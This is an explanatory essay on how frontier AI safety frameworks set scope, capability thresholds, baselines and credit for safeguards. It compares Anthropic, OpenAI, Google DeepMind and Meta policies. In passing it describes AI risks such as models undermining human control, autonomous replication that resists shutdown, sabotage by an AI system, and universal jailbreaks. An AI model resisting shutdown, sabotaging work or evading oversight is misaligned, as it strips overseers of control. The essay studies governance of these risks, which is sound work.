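# Scope Clauses and Credit for Safeguards in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

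## What do frontier safety frameworks do, and what do "scope" and "credit" mean in them?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will find and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or working against the people who run it. Three of the longest-standing frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company writes its own framework, mostly judges its own compliance, and can change the text when it chooses, although California now requires large developers to publish one.

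Much of the text in these documents describes dangerous abilities and protective measures, but how much protection it gives depends on two less conspicuous features, scope clauses and credit. A scope clause sets which risks, models, attackers or activities the company has to assess. Credit is the reduction in assessed risk that a company may claim because it has a safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering what it writes, watching how people use it, restricting who gets access, or guarding its files against theft.

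### The if-then rule and where it came from

In most frameworks, the company promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place before the company goes further. OpenAI applies this rule at two capability levels. It may not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches the Critical level, such safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

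A rule of this form lets a company prepare for abilities that no model yet has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that concrete triggers keep developers from adopting safeguards too early, and from lacking them when the dangerous ability arrives. Another argument is accountability, since a company that has publicly named its trigger finds it harder to decide case by case, under commercial pressure, that a new model is fine. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the milder claim that safety decisions may become ad hoc without thresholds set in advance.

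The research organization METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 19 of that year, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a beta version on December 18. Google DeepMind became the third company with a framework in May 2024, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, when METR updated its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

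Not all twelve follow the if-then pattern in full. METR found some description of safeguards for released models in every policy, but capability thresholds in only nine; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Nine companies had written conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. A company can therefore be one of the twelve without having said which capability would make it stop releasing or developing a model.

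Anthropic, which started this pattern, has also loosened it. Earlier versions of its policy paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0. In the current text, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide list on its own. It still promises to keep its existing protections, or better ones, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For future capability levels, it now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

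OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Credit matters more in a safety case than in a list of controls, because an argument that the risk is low enough has to include some view of how much risk each safeguard removes, which a list can leave out.

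### Inherent risk, credit and residual risk

The vocabulary is easiest to follow away from AI. Suppose an insurer assesses a warehouse full of paint. With no fire protection at all, the insurer reckons, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that fire destroys the building. That is the inherent risk. The owner installs sprinklers, which are a safeguard, and the insurer accepts that they cut the chance to 1 in 500. The credit is the difference, 0.8 percentage points. The residual risk is the 0.2 percent that remains:

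residual risk = inherent risk − credit

An insurer can give too much credit. If somebody has shut the water valve, the sprinklers deserve no credit even though they are still installed, and the residual risk is back at 1 in 100.

A mistake of scope, by contrast, leaves a risk out of the calculation. Suppose the insurer's terms cover only fires that start inside the building, but the timber yard next door adds a further 1 in 200 chance each year that the warehouse burns down, regardless of the sprinklers. The reported figure stays at 0.2 percent, and every number in the insurer's report is correct, but the owner's real exposure is about 0.7 percent. An inspector who doubts the credit given for the sprinklers can test the valve, but the calculation has no entry for the timber yard that anyone could dispute.

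AI developers rarely have figures like these. The Frontier Model Forum describes risk estimates for frontier AI as more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, and when developers do give numbers, they often get them by consulting experts because there is little historical data. The subtraction above therefore shows the order of the reasoning, which a company will usually carry out in words. Anthropic's wording is close to the subtraction. For each threat model (a description of who or what could cause a harm with the model and by what steps), the company says it will analyze the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations." "Mitigation" is the frameworks' usual word for a safeguard.

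### Four decisions, in order

Every framework has to decide what it covers, what level of capability triggers action, whether safeguards count when the company classifies a model, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The order matters because anything excluded at one stage isn't considered at the next. For example, a risk outside the scope has no threshold, and a model below the threshold may never have its safeguards examined under the framework.

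The Frontier Model Forum finds rough agreement on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Every member's framework includes at least two of them. The companies differ on what else they cover. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as of December 2025, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

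A framework's scope depends on which models it covers as well as which harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on legal compliance, applies to models OpenAI has released externally. It covers internally used models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around the company's oversight.

A company could set the threshold that triggers action in several ways. The simplest is to use the amount of computation that went into training, which is easy to measure but can miss small models with dangerous skills. A company could also set a limit on risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they fix an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But those regulators have long records of how aircraft fail, and nobody has the equivalent for AI. Capability thresholds fall between these two, and the Frontier Model Forum reports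 that they have become the most common type. Its example is a system able to give clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

Testers can check for an ability like that more easily than they can estimate a probability of mass death. But capability is only an indirect sign of risk. The same ability may be far more dangerous in one setting than in another, and a threshold based on ability alone doesn't account for the difference. Meta tries to address this by starting from catastrophic outcomes and asking whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one.

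Safeguards usually do not count when a company classifies a model. The Forum defines capability thresholds by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures", and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase for its Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds its framework is built around. This is a no-credit test, meaning that the company classifies the model as if its safeguards did not exist. In the same way, an insurer might class any building full of paint as high-hazard, even if it has sprinklers.

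The reason is that counting safeguards would be circular. Suppose a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to. If the refusals counted, the model could fall below the threshold, and the rule requiring strong safeguards would not apply. The refusals would then be preventing harm, but the company would have no duty to test or maintain them. If users later found a way around them, the classification would immediately be wrong, possibly without anyone at the company knowing.

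Safeguards first count when the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and this judgment needs a different kind of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds, which apply in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without additional safeguards. Crossing it means that the model may need closer assessment and stronger protection, not that harm will follow or that the company must shelve the model. An acceptable deployment threshold (the Forum's term also covers further training) is the test the model must then pass with its safeguards in place.

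Companies define thresholds for enabling capabilities much more precisely than thresholds for acceptable deployment. For enabling capabilities, they specify the attacker's training, the type of weapon and the kind of help. The phrases the Forum collects for acceptable deployment are mostly vaguer. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" them. Amazon adds an example, that malicious users should not be able to draw out the capability reliably. None of these phrases sets an amount of risk, so whether a deployment is judged acceptable depends heavily on who applies them.

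At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and advises on release, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. They also weigh benefits, and Anthropic has to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the identified risks, and why. The same residual risk could therefore be acceptable for a very useful model but not for a less useful one.

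### Which versions apply

The wording of frameworks changes quickly, so any claim about one needs a version number. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, the latest of which was version 3.4.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used version 2 to rate the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases and a safety review between stages of a model's life. OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to version 2 by the start of December.

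Google DeepMind's latest framework seems to be version 3.1, from April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), dated September 23, described new tiers of tracked capability and a higher security level. Both match changes that *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* attributes to the April version, so the article probably concerns that version rather than a newer one. The entries for Meta and xAI come from METR's December 2025 list, and either company may have revised its framework since.

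| Company | Framework | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 | Latest known |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | Rewrite announced August 18, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Latest known |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No number in METR's list | As of December 2025 |
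| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No number in METR's list | As of December 2025 |

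## Which risks, attackers and releases does a framework leave out?

A company can narrow its framework by setting a minimum size of harm, covering only some kinds of risk, ruling out certain attackers, or deciding that a particular release does not count. Much of the wording that does this is in footnotes, where it is easy to overlook. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is in a footnote, as was Anthropic's definition of the employees it would not guard against.

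### How bad the harm has to be

OpenAI limits version 2 of its framework to severe harm, which it defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A poisoning that killed 300 people or a cyberattack that cost $20 billion would fall below this threshold. The threshold applies to what a capability could lead to, not to one incident, so OpenAI would still have to track a capability that might kill 300 people in one attack and 5,000 in another. OpenAI says that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

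Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk." It says it uses the term in its plain meaning, and gives as examples "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems." Read literally, that is a higher threshold than OpenAI's, since an attack that killed several thousand people would not normally destabilize global systems. But the phrase is loose enough for Anthropic to include such an attack if it wants to. The company offers a yardstick only for newly invented chemical and biological weapons, which is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. An outsider can check a scenario against OpenAI's numbers, but a dispute over Anthropic's wording would be about what "catastrophic" means.

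Google DeepMind has lowered the minimum severity of harm its framework covers, but only for some risks. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its main thresholds and cover harm that is "significant but not severe." So far it has written them only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control. A model whose help with hacking could cause significant but not severe harm therefore reaches no threshold. OpenAI also has a lower minimum, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but only in the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law.

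### Which kinds of risk make the list

Severity is one of five tests that a risk must pass before OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, the class that carries thresholds and required safeguards. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for these tests:

- The risk is plausible. OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from frontier AI to severe harm.
- It is measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow a model's potential to cause the harm.
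- It is severe, by the definition above.
- It is net new. Without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, nobody could cause the same harm at that scale, at that cost or with that type of attacker.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

A risk has to pass all five tests, so even a very large harm can be left out. Suppose scammers use a model to take $20,000 each from 10 million people over several years. The $200 billion total would meet the severity test. But the losses build up slowly, and banks and police could act before most of them occurred, so the fraud might well fail the fifth test. The measurability test can also exclude a risk, however dangerous it is, because nobody has yet worked out how to test for it.

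Three areas met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these in every deployment the framework covers. It put five other areas into Research Categories, where its duties are lighter. For those, it promises to develop its threat models, work on better measurements, and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible," but it does not promise to hold back a model that turns out to be good at one of them.

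Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this second group, although OpenAI doesn't regard them as a minor danger. OpenAI explains that the expertise needed to build a working bomb is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and checks that they do. If a model showed real ability in this area, OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, but the framework doesn't define how much ability would require this.

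OpenAI's list also includes autonomous replication, which it defines as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources on its own, to the point of causing severe harm. The listed response is to make the area a Tracked Category, so discovering a dangerous ability would lead first to a change in the framework and only then to required safeguards. Anthropic had similarly replaced its threshold for autonomous replication in October 2024 with a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It had concluded that the ability, at the level it first described, did not justify the stronger protections.

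OpenAI gives some Research Categories more force by tying them to the tracked ones. For example, if a model has reached the High level in cybersecurity and can also carry out long sequences of actions without human direction, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. It doesn't require this report for an equally autonomous model that is below High in every tracked area.

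#### Persuasion

OpenAI's framework had thresholds for persuasion in version 1, but version 2 drops the risk and does not list it even for research. According to OpenAI, persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, and many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. OpenAI now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigates people who break them.

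In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported divided reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion might be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought the change reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a chemical attack.

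The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (who publishes as thezvi) made a more specific objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's old Critical threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz argued that society could not cope with such a model even if it tried to prepare, and that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. This is a good answer to the claim that persuasion is a problem for society to handle. It is a weaker answer to the claim that persuasion is hard to measure, because a company can only act on a threshold if it can tell when a model has reached it.

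Google DeepMind faced the same difficulty and kept a threshold anyway. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts," and if additional harm on a severe scale would reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change a great deal. It argues against very costly protection for the model's files because manipulation does its damage slowly and society has defenses against it. OpenAI also pointed to society's role, but to explain why it handles persuasion elsewhere.

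The framework OpenAI wrote for legal compliance in May 2026 covers manipulation again, including influence operations and election interference. It sets capability tiers for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring released models than by testing them beforehand. OpenAI has still not said how persuasive a model would have to be before the company did anything different.

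The three companies' current lists differ in more than persuasion:

| Risk | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked Category | Threshold, plus a lower tracked level | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Same threshold as chemical and biological | No threshold |
| Cyberattack | Tracked Category | Threshold | No threshold |
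| Persuasion or manipulation | Left out | Exploratory threshold | No threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked Category | Two thresholds | Threshold |
| Models that undermine human control | Research Categories | Lower tracked level | Threshold |

### How Anthropic handles cyberattack without a threshold

The gap for cyberattack in Anthropic's column is surprising, because the company heavily restricts its models to reduce that risk. No version of its framework since May 2025 has had a cyber threshold, though Anthropic used to list the subject. That month, in version 2.2, it put "Cyber Operations" on a separate list of abilities that needed investigation. Anthropic said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and that evidence might show stronger protection to be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same skills. It said it would consult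 experts, test its models before or after release, and consider giving different users different levels of access.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes Anthropic's three tiers of access for security professionals the company has vetted. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and investigating break-ins. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test, though Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a small group of organizations that test things such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic reviews each applicant for this tier together with the US government.

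Anthropic tested the access tiers by giving its Claude Opus 5.5 model five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges. For a user outside the program, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The results suggest that the safeguards make a large difference and that the model is capable of carrying out attacks without them. As reported by Help Net Security, though, the test compared levels of access and did not measure how well the safeguards hold up against someone trying to get around them.

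Anthropic's cyber safeguards may be strong, but its threshold table doesn't include cyberattack. In its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic only has to cover the threat models in that table, so it can choose whether to report publicly on cyberattack. At OpenAI, similar skills led to Astra's formal Critical rating. Customers of either company may encounter similar blocks, but only OpenAI's framework specifies a level of cyber ability at which they are required.

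Anthropic has also removed nuclear weapons from its thresholds. In version 2.2, both weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The corresponding rows in version 3.4 mention only chemical and biological ones. The row on automated research lists weapons development among several fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security, but Anthropic says that for now it will test only AI research itself under that row.

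### Attackers the company does not plan to stop

Safeguards against theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need to run a copy, depend on who might try to steal them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's standard for protecting the weights of its more dangerous models was the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which had to withstand attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. Anthropic excluded governments that specifically target the company, along with about ten other groups with government-level resources. It said further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what these excluded groups could already do.

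On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who "can request time-limited access" to them. The standard therefore still covered employees such as a salesperson with no route to those systems, but it left out the employees who could most easily take the weights, such as an engineer who worked on those systems every day.

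Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat behind the standard involves many people using a model without protections. The company thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so the company thought they added little risk. The standard also applied to models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, but there the company was worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which requires no theft.

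The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks. A thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model, and Anthropic could not fix that afterward the way it can fix a jailbreak. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for protecting weights, which is that their release could allow people to remove any safeguard. Anthropic's reason for excluding hostile governments doesn't apply here either, because a government may already know how to make a biological weapon, but the people who download stolen weights may not. The remaining argument is that such a theft is unlikely because few employees could carry it out. That may be true, but the changelog doesn't estimate the probability.

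Critics at the time also objected to how Anthropic was changing its policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* discussed another promise, made in 2023, that Anthropic would define the next level of protection, including tests for early warning signs, before it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, the current policy did not contain those tests. A spokesperson answered that the company could not change the policy whenever it wanted because changes need its board's approval. Obsolete replied that Anthropic should at least flag important changes more clearly.

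That complaint applies less to the insider exclusion, because Anthropic stated and explained the change in its changelog. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first had to apply it to a model, making the requirement easier to meet just before it took effect.

Anthropic plans to bring insiders back into scope once models are capable enough to automate AI research. It would then log all important development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive, but it has not committed to meeting that standard alone.

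Google DeepMind treats theft by insiders differently from misuse by insiders. To guard against theft, it recommends a security level that can include specialist insider-risk teams and identity checks for staff with sensitive access. To stop employees from using a model to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, it relies on its ordinary background checks and access restrictions, and says nothing further is needed for now.

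In October 2024, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training another on its answers, without needing to break in. Anthropic reasoned that these models were not dangerously capable, so copies of them would not be dangerous either.

### When a release counts

A risk that meets every other criterion for coverage still goes unassessed if the company decides that its framework does not cover the release. OpenAI applies version 2 of its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks it has not already addressed. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release externally, any AI agent that substantially advances the state of the art, and any major change to an existing model's conditions of use, such as publishing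 its weights. The framework also covers smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. In unclear cases, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

OpenAI's rule for small updates is hard to apply because the tests that would reveal an unexpected gain are compulsory only for models that are already covered. OpenAI therefore first needs some other sign of a gain, such as general benchmark scores or reports from staff.

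In the same week that OpenAI published version 2, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that AI companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. OpenAI's position is consistent with version 2 if GPT-4.1 had no plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, but without a report, outsiders had to take the company's word for that.

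Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training for a particular purpose. The text mostly supports this. OpenAI says that versions fine-tuned or distilled from a model below the High level "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures." It makes an exception where there is reason to think that the model has become significantly more capable. Letting customers fine-tune a model can also bring it back into scope.

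Google's dispute that spring was about when it published its safety report. The company first released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, labeled "experimental." According to Obsolete, Google DeepMind then went weeks without publishing a safety report for the model, its flagship, and the first version, in April, had little detail. People were therefore using the model before anyone outside the company could see the test results, though the delay does not prove that Google skipped the tests.

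Under the current version, labeling a model experimental would not by itself exempt a public release from assessment. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first release to outside users, except for low-risk releases, such as those to "a small number of trusted testers." Such a release can skip the assessment even if the model has reached a threshold, provided the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment for later versions of the same model only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for its safety.

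Anthropic avoids some of these arguments by reporting on a schedule. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly released models, whatever it calls them, and certain models used only internally. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analyzed. Other releases can wait for the next report, so they may be in public use for several months before a report covers them. Until early 2026, the company used a more mechanical rule and ran its full tests after a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold or after six months of improvements had built up.

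### The case for a narrow scope

Companies have reasonable grounds for limiting what their frameworks cover. Each added risk category requires new threat models, more tests and more expert time for every covered release, and releases have become more frequent. If a company spread the same staff over twenty risks, it might test less thoroughly for biological weapons risks. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than grow to meet every legal obligation.

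Persuasion is also hard to measure. If OpenAI set a threshold for it without a good test, the company could declare the threshold crossed or not crossed more or less at will, which might give the public false confidence. Google DeepMind compromised by setting an exploratory threshold. It committed to looking for the ability while admitting that its definition may be wrong. OpenAI could have done the same by making persuasion a Research Category, a class it created partly for risks it could not yet measure. Its stated reason for not doing so was severity, which is a judgment about how bad the effects of a very persuasive model could be.

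The companies also point out that other rules can still cover a risk outside the framework. OpenAI bans certain political uses of its products, Anthropic has a Usage Policy against fraud and misinformation, and Google has a wider set of AI safety practices. This arrangement is sensible for lesser harms, and Anthropic's cyber program is evidence that safeguards outside a framework can be substantial. But the companies don't make the same promises about these safeguards. Anthropic has to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, list what it changed and get its board's approval, but the policy sets no such conditions for loosening the cyber blocks.

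## How is a capability threshold written?

Once a company decides a risk is in scope, it has to say how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards are required. For weapons, companies usually describe who might get help, what those people would be trying to do, how much harm could follow, how much the model would help, and what they could do without it.

The High level that OpenAI sets for biological and chemical weapons has all five elements, although the severity comes from elsewhere in its framework:

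- Actor: a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
- Task: creating a known biological or chemical threat.
- Severity: severe harm in OpenAI's general sense, such as thousands of deaths.
- Amount of help: "meaningful counterfactual assistance."
- Baseline: unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

"Counterfactual" means that OpenAI counts only the difference the model makes. If a novice could have found the same instructions in a textbook, the model's answer adds nothing, however alarming it looks. The usual name for this difference is uplift, and a simple way to express it is:

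uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the baseline tools

Testers can also report the ratio of the two chances. Either way, changing any one element changes which models cross the threshold. A model that helps biology graduates but not professional virologists could cross a threshold written for novices but not one written for experts.

### Six weapons thresholds compared

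OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one that is mainly about new weapons. Google DeepMind has one Critical Capability Level for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a renamed and rewritten version of the framework that METR listed in December 2025, describes five chemical and biological threat scenarios. A model that could substantially contribute to any of them belongs in at least the High tier.

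| Threshold | Actor | Task | Severity | Amount of help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | General definition of severe harm | "Meaningful" | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Develop a new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological one | For new threats, comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents | Enough to enable the expert, or to do the work alone | None stated |
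| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Serious potential for catastrophe | "Significantly help" | None stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish | COVID-19 or worse | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 |
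| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Actors with low to medium resources | "Reference scenarios," which the framework does not describe | Severe | Enough to add expected harm | No generative AI |
| Meta, High | Small low- or moderate-skill groups, or well-resourced experts | Any of five scenarios | Medium- or high-impact weapons | "Substantially contribute" | None stated |

OpenAI and Anthropic define their less capable actors by education, while Google DeepMind defines its actors by resources. Help for an unemployed virologist with $5,000 could therefore count toward Google DeepMind's threshold, because the virologist has very little money, but it would not count toward OpenAI's High level, because the virologist is highly skilled. The reverse is true of help for a rich sect with no scientists.

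Anthropic describes the actor in most detail in its threshold for new weapons. The actor is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programs, but without any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead such a project. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it instead of hiring one of those specialists. Anthropic adopted this version in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it was worried about. When it first added a higher weapons threshold in March 2025, the actors were state programs with moderate resources.

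Asking whether a model could replace a specialist is clearer than asking whether its help is "significant." It's still hard to test, because few people know enough to judge whether a model is as good as the specialist, and nobody should carry out the project in question.

Thresholds also differ in the tasks they cover. OpenAI's High level covers creating a threat, while both of Anthropic's thresholds also include deploying it. A model that could guide production but not dispersal might reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, although OpenAI's tests do cover release, which narrows the gap. OpenAI also uses biological tests as its indicator for the whole biological and chemical category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. If a model became dangerous in chemistry first, those tests might be slow to show it.

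Google DeepMind uses expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, expected deaths rise from 10 a year to 30, even though the attack remains very unlikely. Google DeepMind does not say how large an increase has to be to meet the threshold, so its staff must decide whether 20 extra expected deaths a year, or 2, would be enough.

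None of the companies puts a number on the amount of help. Meta's earlier framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but Meta now uses that phrase only in its Critical tier. Uniquely enabling a threat scenario makes a model Critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. A model is also Critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario.

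Meta's threshold for the High tier, where safeguards become a condition of release, requires only that deployment could substantially contribute. This is much easier to satisfy than a uniqueness requirement. For example, a model that helped a small group work out why its experiments kept failing might contribute substantially, even though a human adviser could have done the same.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

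Suppose testers pick a harmless laboratory project about as difficult as making a known biological agent, and give it to large groups of novices. With the tools of 2021, 2 percent finish. With the best AI models of 2023, 5 percent do, and with everything publicly available today, 8 percent do. With a company's new model, 10 percent finish. The company counts help as significant if it at least triples the success rate.

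| Baseline | Success with baseline | Success with new model | Ratio | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 10% | 5 | Yes |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 5% | 10% | 2 | No |
| Everything available today | 8% | 10% | 1.25 | No |

The model and the test are the same in every row, but only a company that used the 2021 baseline would have to add safeguards. None of the thresholds above has today's tools as its stated baseline, although some companies consider rival models later, when they judge the remaining risk.

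A baseline that moves forward with the technology can also let small increases add up. If three successive models raise the success rate from 2 percent to 4, then 8, then 16, each doubles the previous rate, so none crosses the threshold of tripling it when the company compares each model with its predecessor. But the last model makes novices eight times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

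A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes harder to use each year. Testers cannot give volunteers the internet of 2021, and search engines now often answer questions with AI. Eventually every serious new model will far exceed the old tools, and the threshold will no longer separate a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Anthropic's 2023 baseline is two years newer but has the same weakness.

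OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines look similar but may treat technology other than generative AI differently. Google DeepMind's comparison group lacks only generative AI, so it would also benefit if laboratory equipment became cheaper. OpenAI's comparison group has the tools available in 2021. If "tools" includes equipment, some of the improvement OpenAI measured could come from better equipment rather than from the model.

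Anthropic states no baseline for known weapons, which is arguably a bigger problem. "Significantly help" could mean help compared with a library, a search engine or last year's chatbot, and the table shows that the choice could decide whether a model meets the threshold. Meta also states no baseline in its chemical and biological scenarios. It applies a "net new" test like OpenAI's, but only when choosing which outcomes to cover.

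### From wording to evidence

Companies test weapons thresholds using proxies, which are safer tasks that call for some of the same knowledge or skill. They cannot test these thresholds directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release. They include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, and OpenAI also checks whether a model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. For each automated test, OpenAI chose an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold.

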